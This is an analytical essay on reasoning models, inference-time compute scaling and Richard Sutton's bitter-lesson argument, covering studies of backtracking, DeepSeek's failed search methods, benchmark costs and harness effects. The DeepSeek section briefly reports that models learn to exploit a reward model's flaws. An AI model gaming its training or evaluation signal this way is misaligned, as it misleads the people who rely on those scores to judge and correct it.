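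Dots differ from written working because they are the same whatever the model computes, so they carry no result from one pass to the next and add no serial steps. They do let the network do more computation in parallel. A gain from longer text may therefore come from comparing candidates, from consecutive steps or from this extra parallel computation, and a curve of accuracy against length cannot separate them. Length alone is even weaker evidence of search. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 often wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and sometimes about 3,000, on simple sentences that the researchers had included only as controls.

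### Evidence that separates the two

If reasoning models search, they should often replace a candidate answer with a better one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested this in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each model on mathematics problems and used another language model to find every place where a chain reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the answers after the first were no more or less correct than the one before, and usually identical to it. Generally, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

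Comparing complete answers therefore accounts for little of what these models gain from thinking. But the study counts everything before the first answer as forward reasoning, including any approach the model tried and dropped. On hard problems the first answer came later in the chain, which could mean more exploration or a longer calculation. Kang and colleagues also trained models to imitate chains with different numbers of re-examined answers. Models trained on chains with six scored about 4 points higher than models trained on chains with one, and nearly all of the gain came from a better first answer.

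d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted changes of approach within the chain, which is nearer to the point. Across more than a million chains from small models trained with GRPO, about 6% contained one. Such changes did not become more common with training, and chains that contained them were usually less accurate. Part of that is to be expected, since a model has more reason to change course on a problem it finds hard. These were also weak reasoners, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and at most 1,000 training steps, so the result may not extend to models like R1.

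A comparison of answers of similar length suggests that backtracking does not have to be a symptom of confusion. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted backtracks in mathematics answers from four models and grouped the answers by length. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, wrong answers contained more backtracks than right ones in every group. In R1 itself, right answers contained more in six of the seven groups, though the differences were mostly small and a count cannot show that backtracking caused the success. R1, the larger model, may have backtracked at more useful points.

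Prompting a model to reconsider can help even when its unprompted changes of mind do not. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told an uncertain model that it needed to reconsider and had it answer again, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the word "Wait" at set places, a base model's accuracy fell by more than half. Small models seem able to use a second attempt but are poor at deciding when to make one. In a chess program, the programmers supply that part of the search.

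In the best-controlled comparison, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. One model learned from the written record of a search program, including its dead ends, so its chain of thought was clearly a search. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts. With equal compute for answering, separate attempts did better on Countdown, and the single backtracking chain did better on Sudoku.

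The difference in depth between the two games probably explains much of this. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three operations and has 1,152 possible paths, so a few short attempts have a good chance of finding a solution. A Sudoku with 20 cells filled in needs 61 more correct entries. Separate attempts seldom get all of them right, while a model that backtracks can keep the correct part of a failed attempt.

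Qin and colleagues give another reason for the failure on Countdown, one closer to Sutton's concerns. The backtracking model copied the habits of the program it had learned from, including the inefficient ones. Mixing 32 hand-designed search strategies into the training data helped, but the model still did not beat separate attempts. When the team then applied GRPO, the backtracking model overcame the limits of hand-designed search by discovering better strategies. It improved at every compute budget, while the other model improved on its first attempt but did worse when given many.

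A model's search need not appear in the text it writes. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes a word. Its internal states moved towards one answer and sometimes then switched to another, although neither the design nor the training objective called for this. The paper suggests that an ordinary chain of thought may be an incomplete account of a search inside the network. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so the model was choosing among four answers that people had supplied.

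A long chain of thought can be a search, and on a puzzle like Sudoku it can be a better one than repeated sampling. It can also be a calculation that involves no alternatives. On the mathematics tests that made reasoning models famous, most of the measured benefit comes from the reasoning before the first answer, and nobody has yet separated exploration from calculation in that part. Sutton named search because it turns compute into better results without knowledge of the subject. Serial computation does that too, so finding that a model was only calculating would weaken the first premise as worded but not the wider argument about general methods.

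### DeepSeek's attempts at explicit search

DeepSeek also tried two methods with more structure before settling on R1's, and describes both failures in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. One was a process reward model. In principle it solves the problem that GRPO blames twenty sound lines for the mistake that follows them. DeepSeek gives three reasons why it disappointed:

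- In general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
- The language model learns to exploit the scorer's flaws, as it does with other trained reward models.

DeepSeek found that such models were good at ranking finished answers and assisting a guided search, but considered these advantages too small to justify the extra compute they required during large-scale reinforcement learning.

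The other was Monte Carlo tree search, modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted the language model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, which gave the search points at which to branch. A value model trained beforehand guided the search towards answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results, and meant to repeat the cycle so that better models would produce better searches.

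The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 1,200 possible sequences of two moves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible sequences of two tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch point, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best. The second obstacle was the value model, which guides every step, so its errors affect everything the search produces. DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving the models.

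The second obstacle, evaluating partial answers, looks more serious than the number of possible continuations. A language model assigns extremely low probability to most continuations, so a search can ignore them, much as AlphaZero's network steered its search away from pointless moves. But half a chain of thought is harder to evaluate than a Go position. The position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, while the partial reasoning may contain a mistake that the model is about to correct. PPO's value models struggled with long answers for the same reason.

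DeepSeek adds that its failures do not show that these approaches cannot work. It reports no scores for either approach. It found that tree search with a ready-made value model can improve answers, but it could not reproduce the loop of search and learning that had made AlphaZero so strong.

This is mixed evidence for Sutton's claim. The simplest method worked best, and the others contained more human ideas about how reasoning should go. Someone has to decide what counts as a step for a process reward model, and the tags impose a similar decision on tree search. Sutton expects designs like these, modelled on people's ideas about their own thinking, to fail in the long run. Yet the tree search that failed is also the method behind his own example of Go. AlphaZero used it for three different games, so it passes the test of carrying over unchanged to another subject better than most methods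 do.

A defender of Sutton could reply that tree search is general only among games, because it requires separate moves and positions that a program can score. That is a fair point, but if tree search counts as "search" when it wins at Go and as "human structure" when it fails on language, no result could count against Sutton's claim, as Sussmilch complains. A more consistent reading is that DeepSeek's experience supports Sutton on built-in structure and counts against the idea that explicit search improves results wherever people add compute. How well explicit search scales depends on having a good evaluation, which was missing for language.

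### Later work and formal proof

Researchers are still working on tree search for language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning with verifiers, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses tree search to train agents, and *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) surveys a large literature on search and step rewards. To overturn DeepSeek's verdict against tree search, such a method would have to beat plain reinforcement learning at the same total compute, including the compute used for search, and keep its lead as compute grows. R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero and ScaleRL all improved with rewards for the final answer and without tree search.

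Formal proof is a better setting for explicit search. In July 2024, half a year before R1, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's method and searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line. Lean defines what a step is, rejects invalid steps and shows what remains to be proved, which removes most of the difficulties that DeepSeek had with steps in ordinary prose. A valid step may still not lead to a proof, so the search needs a learned estimate of which approaches are promising, as it does in Go. But that estimate applies to an exact position under fixed rules, and the final check does not depend on how persuasive the argument is.

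## What more inference-time compute buys

OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem and 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers. When a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers and picked the best, the average rose to 93%, or 13.9 of the exam's 15 problems. A version of o1 trained further on code scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, without a strategy for choosing which programs to submit.

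The programming scores show how much depends on recognising a correct answer. Compared with what 50 programs chosen at random would have scored, OpenAI's hand-designed selection added 57 points, while allowing 10,000 submissions added 206. The model could write programs good enough for a gold medal but could not reliably identify them. When it could submit thousands of programs, the contest's own tests identified the good ones.

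### Voting and verified sampling

Extra samples improve a majority vote only until it settles on the model's most common answer. A perfect verifier can pick out a correct answer however rare it is, so every new sample is another chance to find one. The table shows the difference on four invented problems.

| Problem | Chance of the right answer | Chance of the commonest wrong answer | Very large vote | Verifier, 10 samples | Verifier, 100 samples | Verifier, 1,000 samples |
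|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 1% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Average | 25% | – | 50% | 68% | 91% | 100% |

The vote gets problems A and B right and C and D wrong, so its average accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The verifier exceeds 50% within 10 samples and continues to improve, though it needs about 70 samples for an even chance of solving problem D.

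A learned scoring function, like the one that ranked o1's 1,000 answers, falls between the two. It can find a right answer that appears in only a few samples, but a larger set of samples is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores higher than every right one.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of samples increased ten-thousandfold. The growth was often almost linear in the logarithm of the number of samples. On tasks without an automatic verifier, the gains from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a learned scorer levelled off after several hundred samples.

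Verified sampling can still take a lot of compute. AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system that predates reasoning models, solved close to 0% of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

### The same vote with different models

How much voting improves results depends on the model's training. OpenAI's launch figures cover three models, including o1-preview, the early version of o1 that the company released first.

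| Model | AIME, one answer | AIME, vote over 64 | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On the AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o scored far lower than a single answer from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%. Lack of compute probably doesn't explain the gap. If GPT-4o's answers averaged 500 tokens, the vote used 32,000 tokens per problem, about as many as R1-Zero could write in a single answer for most of its training. The vote failed because GPT-4o's most common answer was wrong on nearly nine problems in ten, so most of the exam was like problems C and D in the invented example. Reinforcement learning turns some of these into problems like A and B, which a vote can then answer correctly.

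Training can also leave little to gain from voting. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, voting added 5.5 points for GPT-4o but only 0.7 for o1, which mostly repeated the same answer when it was wrong. On the biology questions, voting lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

A verifier can improve GPT-4o's results far more than voting does, as Greenblatt's programs for ARC-AGI-1 showed. So the lack of any way to check answers partly limited GPT-4o's AIME score. But no answer key is available during the exam, and without one, only training makes the extra samples useful.

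In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published scores across many models to estimate how far inference compute can replace training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models in one training-compute band needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but those two counts differ by a factor of only about 14. At any given number of tokens, the models with more training compute scored higher, and past some point extra tokens stopped helping the others catch up. Some of the gap may come from differences in the models' training recipes.

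### Longer thinking from 1,000 examples

A model can learn to use longer thinking from very little training if another model has already written reasoning for it to imitate. In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues looked for the simplest recipe that would work. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half from mathematics websites, and had one of Google's reasoning models write a chain of thought and a solution for each. They discarded badly formatted samples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, covering 50 fields and favouring those with long chains of thought. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours.

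The team then controlled how long the model thought with a technique they call budget forcing. They cut thinking short by inserting the marker that ends the chain of thought. They prolonged it by replacing that marker with the word "Wait" when the model produced it, after which the model often rechecked its answer.

The original Qwen model scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME. Training on the 1,000 examples raised this to 50.0%, and adding "Wait" raised it to 56.7%. The last gain is only two problems, because the test's two papers have 30 problems in all. On GPQA Diamond, budget forcing added three points, or six questions out of 198. The AIME score stopped rising after the team added "Wait" six times, and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into loops.

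Forcing the same word had hurt the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested. A likely reason for the difference is s1's prior training on long chains of thought, though the experiments aren't strictly comparable because Zhang and colleagues inserted the word at set points rather than at the end.

The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. Picking 1,000 questions at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore got most of their improvement from their method and very little from their own compute. But the examples came from a Google model that scored 60% on the same exam, so the low cost of s1 leaves out what Google spent training that model.

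### The price of o3's score

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles provide the widest range of spending on one set of problems. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists average tokens and cost per puzzle for several systems, including o3-preview, the version of o3 that OpenAI submitted in December 2024.

| System and setting | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
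| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, low | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3-preview, high | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

Running o3-preview at its high setting instead of its low one cost about $3,380 more per puzzle and roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. That is far too much to pay for solving a puzzle, but halving the failure rate might be worth the price for a proof or a drug candidate.

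A larger token budget cannot explain the whole jump from o1 to o3-preview. Between its low and medium settings, o1 gained about 12 points per doubling of tokens, and between medium and high it gained about 5 per doubling. Even if it had kept gaining 5 points per doubling up to 335,000 tokens, o1 would have reached only about 56%. The other 20 points must come from something else, possibly o3's additional reinforcement learning and its training on the public puzzles.

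ARC Prize labels o3-preview's method "search + sampling", meaning it explored alternatives within a chain of thought and drew many separate chains. OpenAI had not published the method, and ARC Prize says it had to rely on speculation. Sampling is a safe guess, because 57 million tokens is hundreds of times the length of the longest answer R1-Zero could write. The scores and costs do not show whether the system also searched within each chain.

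### Thinking longer than in training

James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) divides gains from longer thinking into two kinds. In the first, more compute per task improves performance only up to the amount the model used per task in training. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps improving beyond that amount. A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a task in training would benefit from going up to a million only if it were capable of compute extrapolation.

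A few huge training tasks could hide the difference, so Tillman sets the boundary at the 99th percentile. Let N be the compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the earlier trend. If f(x) is the curve fitted to performance up to N, and the model's actual performance at some larger x is

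f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)]

then p is the slope at that point.

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 50% there, and its score had been rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continued, it would score 60% at a million tokens. If it stays at 50% instead, its slope is 0, and if it scores 55%, its slope is 0.5. If its score stops rising at 2 million tokens, its ceiling is 20 times N.

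The distinction matters for Sutton's claim because, without compute extrapolation, a developer must train a model with longer thinking before users can benefit from it. Computation during answering would then add little beyond what the model had already learned to use. With a high ceiling, that computation can itself improve results. Tillman applies the idea to methods that a model learns, such as writing a longer chain or working in a team of agents. It does not cover majority voting, because a separate program adds the extra samples.

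Tillman puts o1 and R1 in the first group and thinks that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the year to November 2026, perhaps only in some subjects. The evidence on the early models is suggestive. s1 gained two AIME problems from extra thinking and then went flat. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of increasing size. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem:

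P(success) ≈ e^(−n / n₀)

Here n is the size of the problem and n₀ is a constant for each model. One would expect this if every unit of work carried the same risk of a mistake the model never repairs. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at size 10 would succeed 81% of the time at size 20 and 35% at size 100. The models wrote more on larger problems, but this did not make up for the extra risk. Larger models had a higher n₀, though it grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

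Neither result measures compute extrapolation directly, because neither compares answer lengths with those used in training. There is weak evidence in the other direction from R1-Zero, whose accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the cap on answer length, so it may have been able to use somewhat longer answers than it had been trained on.

The best evidence for newer models comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of hard tasks, and added earlier results in cybersecurity. Each run on the main tasks had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Whenever the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced older parts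 with a summary so that it could keep working beyond the length it can read at once. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only acknowledged receipt.

Scores in research mathematics, expert-level questions and command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models usually reached higher scores when the budget was large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks required budgets of 10 million tokens or more to solve. AISI also estimated the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model.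 The best models gained far more hours, but the proportional increases were similar, at about sevenfold and sixfold.

These curves fit Tillman's account but do not prove it. Developers do not publish how much compute their models use per task in training, so outsiders do not know N. If a developer had trained on tasks of 50 million tokens, AISI's results would involve no extrapolation. The budgets also count text that the model rereads at each step, so a budget of 50 million tokens includes far fewer tokens of new thinking. When the software reports which answers are correct, some of the gain comes from verified sampling, which helped even AlphaCode.

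The gains also depend on the subject. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders mark against physicians' criteria, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI finds that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and does little when feedback is weak. Tillman likewise expects gains to continue further in mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easy to recognise.

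### Ten thousand agents

Developers can also spend compute on running many agents at once. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system produced the proof, and OpenAI also released a version in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of work by a single agent.

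Mathematics suits a team of 10,000 agents because the team succeeds if just one of them finds a proof that passes checking. The same amount of compute would have been nearly useless on a question where the agents could only vote on the answer.

People dispute how much of the idea came from the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but "not without controversy". Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If a human idea did narrow the search, the agents' compute would have contributed less to finding the approach, though the agents still had to turn it into a proof.

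A single success also doesn't show how the chance of success changes with compute. We can't tell from it whether 100 agents would usually have managed it, or whether a second team of 10,000 would have failed. OpenAI took a more informative approach with an earlier result. In May 2026, one of its internal models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model with no added system for searching through proof strategies. After checking the proof, the company ran its models on the problem repeatedly with different amounts of inference-time compute and measured how often they succeeded at each amount.

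A large compute total can also reflect the size of the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why models now use more compute per task. They take on work that would take a person longer, and they use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same work. The first effect is strong. In AISI's figures, agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on a week's work. A century of agent time on a problem that people had worked on for 90 years may therefore reflect the size of the problem more than how hard the agents thought. Both kinds of growth turn compute into results, as Sutton's claim requires, but only the second shows that thinking longer about the same problem helps.

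### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

The software around a model, which developers call a harness, can matter as much as the amount of inference-time compute. The harness determines what the model sees at each step, what it can store and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts an agent into interactive environments without giving it the rules or the goal, so it must explore, remember and plan.

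GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this run used an adapter from the developer. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

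On the standard harness, the newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one. Switching harnesses raised the older model's score by 37.2 points, almost five times as much. Constantin's title goes too far in crediting the harness alone, because no harness could get GPT-4o to 99.9%. But scores on the standard harness clearly understated what these models could do.

It is less clear whether the harness counts as built-in knowledge or as a general method in Sutton's comparison. People design it, and a harness that contained hints about the environments would be the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton warns against. One that only helps a model keep track of its own work would carry over to other tasks and count as a general way of using compute. An adapter fitted to a developer's models need not contain anything about the puzzles. Still, the gap means that a flat curve on one setup is weak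 evidence that a model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues make the same point about limits on time and on the number of turns, which can produce a plateau unrelated to the model.

### When longer thinking hurts

More thinking can also lower accuracy, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders an answer, it corrects a wrong one with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If these rates stay the same, then after many rounds its accuracy settles at

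a / (a + b)

wherever it started. With a = 10% and b = 5%, that is 67%. A model that begins at 50% improves with more thinking, while a model that begins at 80% gets worse. The same habit can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. A model that can check its answers reliably never gives up a right one, so b is zero and accuracy can only rise.

McFadyen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues, as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance. Ruiloba Portilla similarly found that in most half-year periods, the model that used the most tokens did not have the highest score. That comparison mixes the effect of length with differences between models, since a weak model may write more. The problem also eased over time, as the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew from one period to the next, though not on one test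 of reasoning over long documents.

For recent models, the benefit of more inference-time compute depends on whether the tokens go into one long stretch of reasoning or many separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, the budget at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, reportedly peaks. Scores on the exam still kept rising as the total budget grew into the millions of tokens, spread over many calls and repeated submissions.

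Part of that contrast comes from how the study scored the models. In the runs with feedback, a model stopped as soon as it submitted a correct answer, so it could not go on to replace that answer with a wrong one. Scores in these runs therefore cannot fall as thinking increases, even if further thinking might have been harmful. The study also includes no models from after April 2026, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra. The older findings of harm may not apply to the newest models, but rising scores under these rules do not refute them. A user who doesn't know the answer to a question also has no feedback to stop the model at the right moment.

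## Sutton's objection that language models learn from human text

Missing feedback is central to Sutton's own case against language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people use *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling these models up. Sutton argues that language models mimic people by learning what a person said in a given situation, whereas an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens. In ordinary conversation, the model gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, so Sutton holds that it has no real goal and cannot discover its mistakes.

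Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation and improve with it, up to the limits of the internet, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. The line that language models are not "bitter lesson"-pilled is Patel's paraphrase. Sutton also said that the lesson describes 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

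### From human data to experience

Five months before the interview, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) that experience should replace human text. They define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that existing text doesn't contain discoveries people haven't made yet, such as new theorems. Their proposed agents would act over months or years, and their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results or a resting heart rate. At present, a person often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy that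 its judges fail to appreciate.

The essay is more favorable to reasoning models than Sutton's later remarks. It suggests that the move to learning from experience may already have begun with language models, and gives AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning as examples. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also thought that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was a strong enough foundation to build on. In July 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he then called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Sutton may have become more critical after the essay, or its optimism may have been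 mostly Silver's.

In August 2026, on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed called synthetic data, meaning training data that models or simulators generate, "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of*, Sutton argues that nobody can synthesise other people's minds, that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" compared with the world itself, and that somebody has to decide what data to generate, which brings human judgement back in. According to Sequoia's summary, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, while The Next Web reports that he said this about language. Neither version is based on a measurement, so the figure is best read as a rough statement of how much he thinks is missing.

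### What Sutton says about mathematics and code

Patel asked why reinforcement learning on top of a language model was the wrong direction, given that such a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. "The math problems are different," Sutton answered. He said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is "more like standard planning", in which a system can have the goal of finding a proof. In the empirical world, however, an agent has to learn what its actions lead to.

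That is a large concession, since most of the evidence on reasoning models comes from mathematics and programming. Because Sutton had already set mathematics apart, the theorems AI systems proved in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes result, don't refute him. But the theorems do make it hard to describe those systems as mimicking people.

Sutton conceded less about code. Patel suggested that coding agents were getting better at choosing clean designs when many would work, which looks like good generalisation. Sutton replied that nothing in the algorithms causes this. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the problems it is given. When several solutions exist and the model finds one that generalises well, Sutton credits the researchers, who adjust the system until it does. This resembles the recipe reading of o1. It is hard to refute, because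 anyone can credit a success to unseen adjustments by researchers.

### The objection as an argument

Sutton's objection comes to this:

1. Methods that lean on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that do not.
2. Language models lean on human knowledge, because their training begins with human text.
3. Methods that learn without human text will therefore overtake language models.

Sutton presents the first premise as an observed pattern, not a law. He told Patel that people could always start with human knowledge and then apply the scalable method, and that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because people get psychologically locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

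If lock-in is the mechanism, the industry's behaviour since 2024 is evidence that it is not operating here. Developers who had spent years scaling up pretraining moved to reinforcement learning within months of o1, and according to Lambert they now use more compute for it than for pretraining. They may still be locked into starting with human text, but they have not substituted it for the scalable method, whereas the chess and speech researchers in Sutton's essay did so with their hand-built knowledge.

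### Whether absorbed text counts as built-in knowledge

The second premise conflates two ways of putting knowledge into a machine. Deep Blue's designers specified the value of a rook by hand, whereas a language model learns about rooks from text, using a general algorithm that also works on music or protein sequences. Next-token prediction therefore easily passes the test of whether an ingredient carries over unchanged to an unrelated subject. Sutton seems to accept this. Asked what had surprised him in AI, he named language models and went on to say that the "weak methods", his field's old term for general search and learning, "have just totally won".

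The text does not pass the test so easily, because a model needs text about chemistry to learn chemistry. Its supply also doesn't grow when computation gets cheaper, which is the property that matters most in Sutton's argument. The Next Web cites Epoch AI's projection that developers will use up the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032.

Reaching that limit would take more compute than it might seem. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on about a twentieth as many tokens as the whole stock contains, and using twenty times as much text with a proportionally larger model would take 400 times the compute. However, much of the remaining text is poor, and Silver and Sutton's claim concerns only the text that can still improve a strong model. Pretraining therefore has a limit that people set, as hand-built knowledge does, but unlike hand-built knowledge it has kept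 improving over an enormous range of compute before reaching that limit.

A few days later, Patel (2025) wrote in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that he now understood Sutton's position better, but did not think the finite supply of text made training on it a mistake. He compared text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end (quoted in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*). The comparison supports his view only if something else takes over in time, which Sutton also thinks must happen. They disagree about whether the replacement can be built on top of a language model.

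### Learning that stops at release

Even if reinforcement learning on checkable problems is the replacement, it may not count as learning from experience in Sutton's sense. R1-Zero fits his description well during training, but DeepSeek then froze its parameters, so it does not learn from its users. Sutton considers this a basic defect. He rejects the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

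AlphaZero, one of Sutton's own examples, stopped learning when its training ended and played its famous matches with fixed parameters. If AlphaZero shows that learning from experience scales, freezing a reasoning model after training cannot by itself disqualify that model. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's essay also allows adaptation "by any means", including adaptation to feedback within a model's context. By that definition, a coding agent that runs a failing test, reads the error and changes its approach is learning from experience after release, although only until the session ends.

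Freezing a model's parameters after training matters more for what the model can learn than for how its training scales. Sutton appeals to what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, and no pretraining set contains those. A model can keep such facts in its notes, but Sutton wants them to go into the parameters. This is a serious objection to the idea that today's language models could do any job, but it has little bearing on whether they get better at mathematics with more compute, because mathematics doesn't depend on facts specific to a workplace.

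### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go is Sutton's favourite precedent for dropping human data. The first AlphaGo learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by playing itself. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, trained without human games. When Patel cited AlphaZero as an improvement on a system that was already superhuman, Sutton answered that the improvement came from not using human knowledge.

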